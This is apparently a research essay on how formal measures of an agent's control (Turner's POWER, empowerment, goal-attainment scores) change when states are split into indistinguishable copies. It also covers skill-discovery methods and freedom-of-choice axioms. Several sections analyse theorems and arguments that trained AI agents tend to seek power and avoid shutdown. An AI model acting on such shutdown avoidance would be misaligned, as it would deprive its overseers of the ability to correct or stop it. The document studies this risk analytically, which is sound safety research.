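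Ofer suggested giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, which provides a more general reason to expect shared rewards. "Being off is worth 0.4" is a short description, whereas listing a separate number for each of a million copies takes a long table. The usual way to make this precise is to halve a description's weight for every extra bit.

But there are also far more long tables than short descriptions. Suppose it takes b bits to write down one reward. There are 2ᵇ possible shared rewards for being off, each with weight 2⁻ᵇ, so their total weight is 1. A table of separate rewards needs kb bits, plus c bits to indicate that the description now refers to individual labels. There are 2ᵏᵇ such tables, each with weight 2⁻ᵏᵇ⁻ᶜ, so their total weight is 2⁻ᶜ. The number of copies cancels out. If these are the only two kinds of description,

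q = 1/(1 + 2⁻ᶜ)

The thresholds of 2/3 and 3/4 correspond to c = 1 and c = 1.58 bits, so a preference for short descriptions protects both measures if mentioning the labels takes at least two extra bits. With c = 10, q is 0.999.

The extra length needed to describe separate rewards for the copies depends on the description language. If the language can refer only to what observers see, no description can mention the labels. If its basic vocabulary is a numbered list of states, a table of separate rewards may add hardly any length, and it may even be harder to express that nine of the numbers mean the same thing. Someone who chooses the second language has in effect already decided that the labels matter.

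Turner, too, doubted that simplicity would settle the matter, because many simple reward functions can refer to extra details such as a log. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors, made a similar point about the original theorems. Given any simple reward function for which seeking power isn't optimal, a short additional program can search for a suitable swap of states and apply it, producing an only slightly more complex reward function that favours seeking power. As in the calculation above, the number of extra bits doesn't grow with the number of states.

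### Do the counts predict what trained systems do?

Turner and colleagues note that counting every rearrangement equally is an assumption, since designers try to specify good reward functions and may be more likely to choose some rearrangements than others. Also, a trained system won't necessarily pursue the reward function its designers used to train it.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the counts to trained agents. They assume that the agent learns a reward function at random from those for which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. It then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Training hasn't constrained the rewards of the states it can now reach, so one can still rearrange those rewards freely. If the agent has n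 suitable states it can keep returning to by carrying on, at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions compatible with its training lead it to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar make another assumption that prevents a chosen split from reversing this result as well. In their model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects that reward forever. Without this assumption, a split might reverse the result. If the agent never saw D in training, the set of compatible goals doesn't require D's copies to share a reward, so q could be 0.

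Suppose that in the example world the agent collects the reward of D, or of whichever copy it enters, only once, while B and C keep giving rewards. At γ = 0.99, going left can then be optimal only if the rewards of B and C are both below about 0.02. This happens for about 1 in 2,500 reward functions. Adding copies cannot raise that share, because the best copy gives at most a single reward of 1, while even a mediocre B or C gives rewards for a long time. The result depends on rewards never being negative, which Krakovna and Kramar also assume. If every state had a negative reward, the agent would benefit from shutting down because it would stop collecting them.

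So whether splitting matters depends partly on the agent's goal. A choice of off states is useless to an agent that receives reward only while it is running, but it could be useful to one that cares about the world after shutdown, if the states differed in a way that mattered to its goal.

Turner disputed the assumption that trained agents learn a random compatible goal. In one experiment, an agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent tended to head for the top right and to look for cheese more strongly once there. Countless other goals are also compatible, such as reaching the bottom left corner in any maze not used in training, so an agent that learned one at random would be very unlikely to behave this way. Krakovna replied that the set of compatible goals was not meant to predict behaviour in general,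 but that one might still be able to predict a tendency to seek power.

The maze experiment is also weak evidence about splitting. The agent's behaviour in new mazes reflected features it had seen while earning rewards. If that is typical, agents will treat copies alike, because copies have the same features. Assuming that the reward of every unseen state can vary freely would then be a poor way to predict what an agent does.

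*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* takes the objection to counting further with Thorstad's "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that replaces shutdown. If defenders of the theorems accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay, then telling agents about it would be an easy way to make them harmless. If they answer that the agent would value Dreamland's states alike, they can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

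The second answer is less damaging than Thorstad suggests. One can give similar rewards to the states of Dreamland, or to the copies of D, without doing the same for visibly different states such as B and C. Going right can therefore still come out ahead when one counts distinguishable outcomes. The dilemma does show that counting states isn't enough, and that one also needs some idea of which differences between them will matter for the agent's goals.

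Thorstad also doubts that a larger number of bad options makes bad behaviour more likely. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, and listing more crimes would increase the proportion that do. But this hardly affects the chance that an ordinary upbringing produces a criminal. The same argument applies to the million off states, which add rearrangements that favour shutdown but don't change how the agent acquired its goals.

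*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats power-seeking as established for optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, for learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and in small experiments on grids. It leaves open the empirical question of whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

One argument for avoiding shutdown doesn't depend on counting. Tarsney distinguishes several senses in which one position can give an agent more power than another. In the simplest sense, the agent can bring about everything from the more powerful position that it could from the other, and something else too. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position. In a looser sense, the agent's options in one position need only match those in the other after a relabelling, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Tarsney proves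 that an agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more of this looser kind of power as the other, but not always more likely.

Splitting can reverse the looser comparison but not the simpler one. If H had extra buttons leading to D, an agent could go right and still switch itself off later. After a chosen split, H would lead to all k copies as well as to B and C. Its POWER would be (k + 2)/(k + 3), which is higher than L's k/(k + 1) for every k. With γ near 1, going right would never be worse, because the agent could still reach its favourite copy of D from there.

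Tarsney argues similarly that, with some idealisation, an agent that stays alive can get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. The argument applies whenever an agent that avoids shutdown now can still shut down later with the same result. The advantage of avoiding shutdown may be small, though. With nine copies, this modified H would have a POWER of 0.917, compared with 0.9 for L. With a million copies, going right would be strictly better for only about 2 reward functions in a million, and for the rest the agent's first move would make no difference.

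## What if the copies can be told apart a little, or only later?

So far every split has produced perfect copies, but states that a modeller takes for copies may differ. A sensor may pick up a faint difference between them, or they may look the same now and behave differently later. Merging perfect copies restores the original model and its scores, but merging states that are only nearly copies can also erase real control.

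### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a chosen split divides D into D₁ and D₂, and the machine is very slightly warmer in D₂. The agent's sensor reports "cool" or "warm", and in both states it is wrong with probability ε. Every reading identifies the state when ε = 0, but the readings carry no information about the state when ε = 0.5. D₁ and D₂ are then copies, as long as nobody has a better sensor.

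Someone who knows which button the agent pressed in L is still unsure what the sensor will report. That uncertainty is the binary entropy of ε:

h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The reading has at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when the agent presses both buttons equally often. With one look, the sensor empowerment of L is therefore 1 − h(ε). Near ε = 0.5, this is roughly proportional to the square of the sensor's advantage over guessing, so it rises slowly at first as the sensor improves.

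The reachable-state count is 2 for every value of ε, including 0.5. POWER also stays at 2/3 if each state's reward is drawn separately. Raw-state empowerment stays at 1 bit, so it exceeds sensor empowerment by h(ε). This is the largest gap that Csaky's bound allows, because a sensor reading can leave at most h(ε) of uncertainty about the state.

POWER does respond to ε if one attaches rewards to readings instead of states. Let "cool" and "warm" each draw a reward. An agent in D₁ then collects the "cool" reward a fraction 1 − ε of the time and the "warm" reward otherwise, and in D₂ the fractions are reversed. The midpoint of the two rewards has mean 1/2. The better state beats the midpoint by (1 − 2ε)/2 times the gap between the rewards, which averages 1/3, so

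POWER(L) = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)/6

| ε | Sensor empowerment, one look | POWER, rewards on readings | POWER, rewards on states | Reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.533 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.633 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.663 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 |

Sensor empowerment rises gradually as ε falls below 0.5 only if the number of readings is limited. An agent in a terminal state stays there, so its sensor can take another reading at every step. If the errors are independent, the share of "warm" readings settles near ε in D₁ and near 1 − ε in D₂, and a long enough record shows which state the agent is in. At ε = 0.4, ten readings carry 0.25 bits about the button and a hundred carry 0.92. At ε = 0.499, it takes about a million readings to reach 0.92 bits. As the number of readings grows, empowerment approaches 1 bit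 for any ε below 0.5 but stays at 0 when ε is exactly 0.5, so the smooth curve becomes a jump in the limit.

The number of readings that count depends on the version of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues' n-step version uses only the final observation, so the score stays at 1 − h(ε) for every n unless the agent remembers earlier readings. A version that takes the whole trajectory as its output pools all the readings. Pooling doesn't help if the sensor repeats its errors, as a badly calibrated thermometer might, because a second reading then adds no information.

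POWER with rewards on readings doesn't depend on the number of looks, since the agent collects the same average reward per step however long it stays. The number of looks would matter if the reward depended on the whole record of readings. For example, rewarding the agent for a record that is mostly "warm" over a million steps would separate even states that differ very slightly.

### A difference that appears later

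Suppose an agent can pick one of two boxes that look identical. Box 1 stays dark forever. Box 2 is dark one step after the agent picks it, but lights up at the second step and stays lit.

One step after the choice, the agent sees a dark box either way, so its one-step sensor empowerment is 0. After two steps it sees a dark box or a lit one, depending on its choice, so its two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

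A modeller who considered only how the states look now would merge the two dark boxes into one. The merged state needs a single probability of lighting up, which can't depend on the agent's choice. The agent therefore has no influence over the light in this model, and its empowerment is 0 for any number of steps. With γ near 1 and a separate reward for each state, POWER also falls, from about 2/3 in the correct model, where the agent can choose permanent darkness or permanent light, to 1/2 in the merged model.

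This error is in the opposite direction to the one from splitting D, because the agent really could decide whether there would be a light. If box 2 took a year to light up, sensor empowerment would be 0 over any shorter period, and someone who watched the boxes for eleven months would have no reason to distinguish them. So copies must have the same future as well as the same appearance.

### When is it safe to merge states?

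Two states can be merged only if every observer gets the same observations from both and if, for every action, both have the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. If the model has rewards, they must be equal within each group.

One can apply this rule to a finite model by first grouping all the states that look alike, then splitting any group whose members differ in their probabilities of moving into each group, and repeating until no group splits. Each round that changes anything adds at least one group, so a model with n states needs at most n rounds. The copies of D stay in the same group throughout. The two dark boxes start in the same group, but the next round separates them because only box 2 leads to the group of lit boxes.

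Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, arrive at a similar idea from a practical problem. They want to test AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment, but accurate simulations take a lot of computation. They argue that a simulation only has to reproduce the agent's possible actions, the outcomes that affect it and the statistical relationship between sequences of the two. If two world models match in these respects, the agent can't tell them apart, however intelligent it is, so the designer can use the smaller one.

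This guarantee covers one agent with one set of sensors, whereas a test for copies has to count everybody's readings as outcomes. Rosas and colleagues also allow an outcome to include a reward signal. If it does, states with different rewards produce different outcomes, and the designer can no longer merge them.

The exact rule keeps nearly identical states separate. At ε = 0.5 it merges D₁ and D₂, which lowers the count from L to 1 and POWER to 1/2. At ε = 0.4999 it keeps them apart, so the count is 2 and POWER is 2/3. The rule therefore corrects the scores for perfect copies, but it makes the count and POWER jump where one would expect them to change gradually.

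A modeller could also merge states that are only approximately equivalent. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* shows that if the merged model is solved exactly, the error in optimal value is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the mismatch between the merged states, counting differences in both their immediate rewards and where their actions lead. Suppose the rewards of D₁ and D₂ differ by 0.01. At γ = 0.99, merging them changes optimal value by at most 1, where values can reach 100. If the two rewards are independent draws, they differ by 1/3 on average, and the bound is about 33. Approximate merging is therefore safe for POWER only when the two states have nearly the same rewards under the goals being averaged over.

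Another difficulty with approximate merging is that small differences add up. A lamp might have a thousand brightness settings, with neighbouring settings too similar to tell apart by eye. If the modeller merges every pair of neighbours, all thousand settings end up in one state, including off and full brightness. The modeller can avoid this by limiting how much any two settings in a group may differ, but then some neighbouring settings must go into different groups even though nobody can tell them apart.

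### Skills that barely differ

A practical version of this problem arises in unsupervised skill discovery, a area of machine learning in which an agent learns a range of behaviours without any task reward. At the start of each episode, the training program gives the agent a random number or vector z, called a skill, which influences its actions. Many methods reward the agent for increasing the mutual information between z and the states it visits. In a common version, a second network predicts z from the state, and the agent gets a larger reward when the prediction is better. This encourages the agent to behave differently under different skills, however much or little the results differ.

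Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that an agent can get the maximum score for tiny differences between states. Rescaling the states doesn't change mutual information, so leaning by a centimetre signals a skill as well as walking ten metres if the network can read both exactly, and leaning is easier to learn. In their experiments with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, two established methods, DIAYN and DADS, learned to hold various postures on the spot instead of walking.

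Their own method, LSD, adds a distance requirement. The agent learns a map φ from states to points, and earns reward when φ moves in the direction that the skill z specifies. The map may not place two states farther apart than they really are:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

The agent can therefore increase its reward only by changing the state by a large amount. Park and colleagues sampled 200 trajectories and counted how many one-by-one squares of the floor the robot entered, averaging over eight training runs. On both Ant and a simulated humanoid, LSD covered more squares than any of the six earlier methods, even though some of them had extra help, such as identifying skills from the robot's position alone.

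Two other results bear more directly on small differences. On Ant and on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, agents trained with DIAYN and DADS ended closer to their starting state than agents following a random policy. And when Park and colleagues used the learned skills to make HalfCheetah jump hurdles, DIAYN and DADS did worse after 2 million training episodes than after 500,000, while LSD improved. One would expect this if more training on mutual information favours still, predictable poses.

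The largest gap comes from a simpler test, but it is weak evidence about tiny differences because the test mostly measures how well each method handles goals farther away than those in training. In the test, a point moves around a plane and has 100 steps to reach a random goal. When the goals lay within 10 units of the centre along each axis, LSD reached all of them and DIAYN reached 41%. Within 80 units, LSD reached 92% and DIAYN 5%. A version of DIAYN trained from a fixed starting point also reached every goal within 10 units, but only 15% within 80.

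LSD needs a sensible distance between states, which camera images don't provide, because a small movement can change many pixels and a large one only a few. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, replaced the distance with the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. They tested the method in five simulated environments against 11 earlier methods, mostly with eight training runs each. METRA was the only method that discovered ways to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid around from 64-by-64-pixel images alone.

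Measuring distance in steps can reduce the credit for trivial differences, but it does not solve the problem of copies. No sequence of actions leads from D₁ to D₂, so the number of steps between them is infinite. A version of METRA whose map took state labels as input would reward an agent in L for pressing different buttons. METRA ignores copies only when its map takes observations as input, because identical observations must then map to the same point.

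Ji and colleagues prove a related result about how useful empowerment is to an agent that will receive its task later. In a finite model, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward function, provided the reward distribution has no preferred direction. In a continuous world where rewards vary continuously, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow almost no adaptation. For example, an agent with 1,024 buttons, each of which moves a pointer to a different position within the same millimetre, has 10 bits of empowerment if its sensor is perfect. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best position is worth at most 0.001 more than the worst.

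Researchers still debate the remedy. *COLLIE* (2026) repeats that mutual information may lead to static behaviour, and treats distance-based methods as a leading alternative. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a drawback of these methods. In a version of its method built on METRA, with all positions measured relative to the robot's own body, a repetitive motion ended in the same state as it began, so the distance covered and the reward were both zero.

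METRA may also be closer to the older methods than it first seemed. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), Zheng and colleagues later analysed METRA as a form of mutual-information skill learning. This fits the original diagnosis by Park, Choi and colleagues that the mutual-information objective has infinitely many equally good solutions and training finds the easiest. The objective allows trivial skills but doesn't require them, so details of the method can decide which solution the agent learns.

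### Which states does an empowered agent merge?

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, which uses METRA for its main experiments, examines which differences between states this kind of training preserves. The network that predicts the skill takes a starting state and a later state as input and can encode each separately. The paper's theorems assume that these encodings keep only information that helps identify the skill.

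Two starting states then get the same encoding if every action in one has a matching action in the other with the same consequences. The matching actions may have different names, as in two versions of a game that swap the jump and crouch buttons. Two later states get the same encoding if, from any given starting point, every policy reaches them with probabilities in the same ratio.

Neither condition is enough for safe merging. In the paper's example, an agent walks up to a door that is either locked or open by chance. Every policy reaches the two states equally often, so their encodings as later states are the same, but an agent at the open door can do much more. Merging the two states would erase real control, just as merging the two dark boxes would.

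In the opposite case, two states have the same future but the agent reaches them by different actions. The experimenters computed empowerment in a small MDP with such a pair, then repeated the calculation, requiring both states, as later states, to give the same probabilities for which skill the agent had used. Empowerment at the starting state fell from 0.69 (ln 2, or 1 bit) to 0. The constraint removed influence that the agent could observe if the two states look different, but only the kind of bit that a chosen split adds if they look the same. A rule based only on the future treats both cases the same way, so the safe rule also requires the same observations.

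The theory assumes that the agent sees the full state, so in the example world the method would use the labels of D's copies. For an agent that starts in S or L, the method would merge the copies after a random split, because every policy reaches each copy equally often, but not after a chosen split, because different buttons lead to different copies. Raw-state empowerment gives the same result.

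The paper also proves that an agent can achieve maximum empowerment while ignoring features that it can't influence and that don't affect anything it can influence. The experiments tested this by adding five random numbers to the state of a point in a maze, ten to the state in Ant, and a patch of random pixels to images of a kitchen. In all three environments, the learned encoding varied at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant features than with the noise. Agents that learned a task from these encodings earned more reward than agents that learned from the raw, noisy states. In the maze, the encodings still ignored the noise when its statistical pattern differed from the one in training.

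Encodings that ignore noise can also lose information that matters. The paper gives an example of two states with three actions each. Two of the actions have the same results in both states, and the third produces a mixture of those results, with different odds in each state. Because the third action only mixes the results of the other two, empowerment is highest when the agent never uses it. The encodings therefore merge the two states, although an agent with a particular goal might care about the odds. The paper rules out such merging for deterministic worlds in which every pair of relevant states can be reached from some common starting point in the same fixed number of steps. In 50 random five-state worlds of this kind, the encodings kept all the states apart.

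These experiments are good evidence that training for control can discard differences that chance produces, like those in a random split. They don't test whether it discards trivial differences that the agent can produce itself, such as Ant's postures. Agents trained with DIAYN and DADS devoted their skills to those postures.

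## Which of the changes are real gains in control?

Splitting a state changes only the model, so it can't let the agent do anything new. A higher score after a split might still be more accurate if the original model left out a choice that the agent really has. Judging this requires a standard for which differences between states a measure of control should count. The researchers who proposed the measures offer three standards, which agree more about copies than about anything else.

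### Three standards

Klyubin and colleagues count a difference if the agent can bring it about and perceive that it has done so. They follow the psychologist James Gibson, who proposed that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there. They also mention mobility in Othello, which is the number of moves open to a player. By that rule, room L with nine buttons would have a mobility of nine, but empowerment depends on the perceived results of the moves. They suggest that an agent eaten by a predator, which is close to being in D, has zero empowerment because all its actions now have the same effect.

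Turner and colleagues represent goals by reward functions, and for them a difference counts if a reward function the agent might be given can depend on it. By itself, this standard makes every label count, because a reward function in their theory can assign any number to any state. In replying to the million-states objection, Turner narrows the standard by tying the list of states to the agent's actual encoding.

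For Heitzig and Potham, a difference counts if it helps someone attain a goal they might hold. They draw on the capability approach in welfare economics, which asks what people are able to do and be. They treat a goal as the set of states in which the person would regard it as attained, so "being off" is one goal whose set contains all the copies of D. They want to include any condition that a human might desire, rather than try to find out a person's current goals, which change and are hard to identify. They suggest deriving the list of goals from the way large language models represent human goals in general. Such a list would be unlikely to contain "being in D₄ rather than D₇".

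### Caring about what nobody can detect

One could object that all three standards are too narrow, because people care about things they will never find out about. Someone may want a friend to keep a promise to them after their own death, or want a faithful spouse rather than one who hides an affair perfectly. If these wishes matter, perhaps a wish to end up in D₄ matters too.

But the promise and the affair don't involve copies. Two states are copies only if nobody could observe a difference between them, and here the friend knows whether they kept the promise, and the spouse knows about the affair. A correct model therefore already keeps these states apart, even if the person who cares never finds out.

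A harder case is a widow who owns her husband's ring and a perfect replica. If she puts one on and everyone, including her, forgets which it was, no measurement could show whether she is wearing the original, and nothing that happens later will depend on it. She might still sincerely prefer to be wearing the original, even though the two possible states differ only in their past.

The labels in a chosen split can record the past in the same way, since D₃ means being off after pressing button 3. Somebody could care about having pressed button 3, but the agent could already press it when the model had a single D, so the split gives it no new way to satisfy that preference. If the choice of button matters in itself, L already gave the agent real control, and L's original score was too low. A modeller can correct this without copies by attaching a reward to the press, in a model that allows rewards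 for state-action pairs.

D₃ and D₄ might instead differ now in some property that never affects anything else. That would be a difference in the world rather than only in its description, but no experiment could reveal which button produces which property. An agent that wanted D₄ could therefore only guess, and would be right one time in k.

A chosen split isn't a real gain in control just because people care about undetectable facts. Their concern can show that a model left out something they value, but the way to fix that is to describe the missing thing in the model rather than adding more states after it.

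### The verdicts

The table applies the standards to the four splits. "No" means that the split reveals no control that the original model had missed.

| Standard | Chosen split of D | Random split of D | Unreachable copies of D | Split of L or H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can perceive the difference | No | No | No | No |
| A reward function can depend on it | Only if rewards can read labels | No | No | Only if rewards can read labels and the agent picks the copy |
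| It helps someone attain a goal | Only if someone wants a particular copy and knows which button leads there | No | No | Only under the same conditions, and if the agent picks the copy |
| Someone cares, though nobody can detect it | No, because the agent could already choose the button | No | No | No, for the same reason |

The conditions in the chosen-split column can't hold for true copies, because nobody can read the labels or learn which button leads to which copy. So although the last two measures can be made to increase under a chosen split, the standards that motivate them don't justify the increase.

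A random split can't be a gain by any standard, because the agent has no influence over which copy it enters. The fall in the POWER of S isn't a real loss either, because an agent that goes left is still certain to be off, as it was before the split.

Unreachable copies can't be a gain either, and splitting a room that the agent passes through raises the same issues as splitting D.

### Visible differences that nobody wants

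The standards disagree when someone else can see the differences but the agent can't. The unseen box on the grid adds nothing to the agent's empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it. But if a neighbour wants the box out of a doorway, an agent that can push it out can attain someone's goal. By Heitzig and Potham's standard, the box therefore adds to the agent's control, even though the agent notices nothing.

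Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which the disagreement is reversed. A person stands in a hub surrounded by N rooms, and entering each room satisfies one goal the person might have. The hub also has a board of m visible switches that are irrelevant to every goal. An assistant can connect either the doors or the switches, but not both. At each of T steps, the person can try to enter a room, try to flip a switch, or wait. Once the person enters a room, they stay there.

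If the assistant connects the switches, the person can flip one of the m switches or leave the board alone at each step, which gives m + 1 distinguishable moves. Every sequence of moves produces a different history, so empowerment over the whole history is T log₂(m + 1). If the assistant connects the doors, the person can enter any of N rooms at any of T steps, or never enter one. This gives NT + 1 histories, so empowerment is log₂(NT + 1).

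With 1,023 switches, ten steps and a hundred rooms, the board gives 100 bits of empowerment and the rooms about 10. An assistant that maximised empowerment would connect the board, and the person could not reach any of their hundred goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board gives more empowerment than the rooms whenever there are at least N + 1 switches, and that the margin grows without limit as switches or steps are added. They take the example seriously because people's goals are usually few and coarse compared with the detail of the world. For example, we want a room to be clean but don't mind where each particle of dust is.

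The result also holds if the output is only the final state instead of the whole history. The person can then produce any pattern on the board that takes ten flips or fewer, which gives about 78 bits. With the doors connected, there are 101 possible final states, which gives about 6.7 bits.

POWER also gives the useless board a higher score than the doors if each state draws its own reward. As γ approaches 1, the score with the doors connected approaches 101/102, or about 0.990, because a person can settle in the best of 101 states. With the switches connected, a person can settle in the best of 2¹⁰²³ patterns, and the score is almost exactly 1. The difference is small because POWER cannot exceed 1. If each location instead draws one reward whatever the board shows, the switches score only 1/2, because a person at the board can get only the hub's reward, while the doors still score about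 0.990.

One could defend the board because its 1,023 switches can store a long message, or because somebody might come to like a certain pattern. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who uses the board to signal which goal they have. Signaling one of a hundred goals takes fewer than 7 of the 100 bits, and the signal doesn't open any doors. They also acknowledge that a different list of goals would give different numbers and that they didn't consider goals outside the list.

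The person really does control the switches, and anyone can see the pattern change, so the board gives a real gain in influence, though not in the ability to get what one wants. A chosen split of D increases neither. Whether to measure influence or that ability depends on the measure's purpose. The board may be worth learning about for a robot that is exploring without a task, but an assistant that is supposed to help somebody shouldn't lock the doors because of it.

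Empowerment and goal attainment also rank states differently outside artificial examples. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches. They ranked the states in each environment by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, which means the two rankings put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. The two measures are related, but choosing between them matters even when people care about every outcome.

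### What happens if every copy is a goal?

The measure that protects people against the switchboard is Heitzig and Potham's, which adds up goals by how well a person could attain them:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Here C(g) is the discounted probability that a person starting in state s would attain goal g if they tried, and ζ is the exponent that gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably.

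Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to at least one goal, so an agent in L gets credit for the goal of being in L. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise count no goal as attained at the start. With this convention and no discounting, L scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits before the split and H scores 1 bit, which match their empowerment values.

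Suppose the modeller splits D into nine copies and lists each copy as a separate goal, with ζ = 2. Under a chosen split, the person can attain any of the nine goals with certainty, so the sum is 9 and L is +3.17 bits. Under a random split, they attain each goal with probability 1/9, so the sum is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9 and L is −3.17 bits.

Two descriptions of the same room therefore receive the best and the worst possible scores for nine outcomes at ζ = 2, even though no observer could tell them apart. If a single goal covers all the copies, the person is certain to reach it under either split, and L scores 0.

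The negative score comes from a penalty for uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is at least as high as a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Under the random split, the action carries no information and the remaining uncertainty is 3.17 bits, all of it about labels. The score would be −1.58 bits with ζ = 1.5 and 0 with ζ = 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow ζ = 1, but Heitzig and Potham's axiom of reliability preference requires ζ > 1. Changing ζ does not affect the 3.17 bits that a chosen split adds.

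Heitzig and Potham mention that one could replace the plain sum with an average over beliefs about which goals people hold. A modeller might then give each copy a ninth of the weight that "being off" had. This returns the chosen split to 0 bits, but under the random split the weighted sum is 9 × 1/9 × (1/9)² = 1/81, so the score is −6.34 bits. As with reachability, one has to merge the copies before calculating the score.

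The +3.17 bits are also doubtful because they depend on the person knowing where each button leads. Heitzig and Potham calculate C(g) from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Nobody can find out which button leads to D₄, so a realistic person would press the buttons in the same way whichever copy they wanted. If they pressed at random, they would attain each copy with probability 1/9, and the chosen split would score −3.17 bits, the same as the random split. If they always pressed button 1, they would always attain one goal and never the other eight, and the score would be 0. No way of pressing that ignores the goal can score above 0. So even for someone who wants D₄, the chosen split is a gain only if the behaviour model lets them read the modeller's labels.

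Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show how much it matters to know which control does what. A person has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. In a second version, somebody has swapped the controls, and the person goes on using them as before. In both versions the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing, but in the second the person never attains it. The information is the same because it measures only how well an observer who knows about the swap can work out the person's goal from the outcome.

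The list of goals could also affect what an assistant builds. Heitzig and Potham work out how many options their assistant would offer a person who tends to pick the right one but sometimes errs. With too few options the person can attain few goals, and with too many they make too many mistakes. The best number is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses. At β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19. If each copy were a goal and the behaviour model assumed that people knew the wiring, the assistant would want to fit L with 19 off buttons. If one goal covered all the copies, it would see no benefit in adding a second. An assistant that maximised raw-state empowerment would be worse, since it would go on adding buttons without limit.

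### Does POWER judge control better than empowerment?

Turner and colleagues argue that it does, citing examples where empowerment gives strange results. One is the world in which the score alternates between even and odd numbers of steps. Another compares two worlds that have equal empowerment for every number of steps, although one gives the agent more control over its route.

A small version of the second example has two middle states, X₁ and X₂, and two terminal states, Y₁ and Y₂. The agent starts by choosing a middle state. In the restricted world, X₁ leads only to Y₁ and X₂ only to Y₂. In the free world, the agent can go from either middle state to either terminal state. In both worlds, the agent can be in either of two states after n steps, for every n ≥ 1, so Klyubin and colleagues' n-step empowerment is always 1 bit.

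An agent in the free world can collect the better reward at each stage, while an agent in the restricted world may have to give up a good middle state to reach a good terminal one. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at the start of the free world is 2/3 for every γ. In the restricted world at γ = 0.5, it is 37/60, or about 0.617, the expected value of the larger of two averages, each of a middle reward and a terminal reward. The gap disappears as γ approaches 1 because the weight on the middle reward approaches 0.

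POWER gives the right result here, since the extra choice is real and visible. But the example only counts against information measures that use the final observation alone. Turner and colleagues suggest that the agent's whole trajectory could be used as the output, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit in the restricted world and log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the free one. They still prefer POWER for MDPs because its definition uses optimal value.

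The test with copies reveals a different weakness. Turner and colleagues' examples take the list of states as given, so they don't show what happens when the same situation is listed twice. When each copy has its own reward, POWER gives L a score of 0.9 at k = 9, while sensor empowerment stays at 0. Each measure can be repaired without losing its advantage in the other test. Empowerment calculated from the whole sequence of observations is still unaffected by copies, and POWER with one reward per group of copies is still higher in the free world. The examples therefore support POWER over the original n-step formula, but don't show that a measure based on value is a better way to determine which differences count.

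### How economists met the same problem

Economists who study freedom of choice compare opportunity sets, which are lists of options open to a person. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking these sets:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- Adding a second option to a set that has only one increases freedom.
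- If one set offers at least as much freedom as another, this remains so when the same new option joins both, and the reverse also holds.

Together, the axioms imply that the only possible ranking is by the number of options, though each sounds harmless on its own. Pattanaik and Xu called ranking by number a "naive principle".

In the example world, the first axiom implies that {D₁} offers as much freedom as {B}. By the third axiom, adding D₂ to both sets preserves this equality, so {D₁, D₂} offers as much freedom as {B, D₂}. Likewise, {D₂} equals {C} by the first axiom, and adding B to both makes {B, D₂} equal to {B, C}. So two copies of being off offer as much freedom as B and C. The second axiom ranks {D₂, D₃} above {D₂}, and adding D₁ to both ranks three copies above two. L therefore equals H at k = 2 and exceeds it from k = 3, as it does on the reachable-state count.

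Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, illustrate the standard objection with a choice of transport. Being forced to travel in a blue car may leave a person no less free than being forced to take the train, but a choice between a blue car and a red car seems to offer less freedom than a choice between a train and a red car. They cite a medieval version from Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is worth more than a stone, but that two angels need not be worth more than an angel and a stone.

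The car example counts against the third axiom, because adding the red car adds more freedom for somebody who had only the train than for somebody who already had a blue car. One can still accept the second axiom for cars, since a choice of colour may add a little freedom. Perfect copies break both the second and third axioms, so only the first still holds. They break the second because a person who can enter D₁ or D₂ has no more freedom than one who can enter only D₁, since neither has anything to decide. They break the third because adding D₂ to {B} creates a choice, but adding it to {D₁} doesn't.

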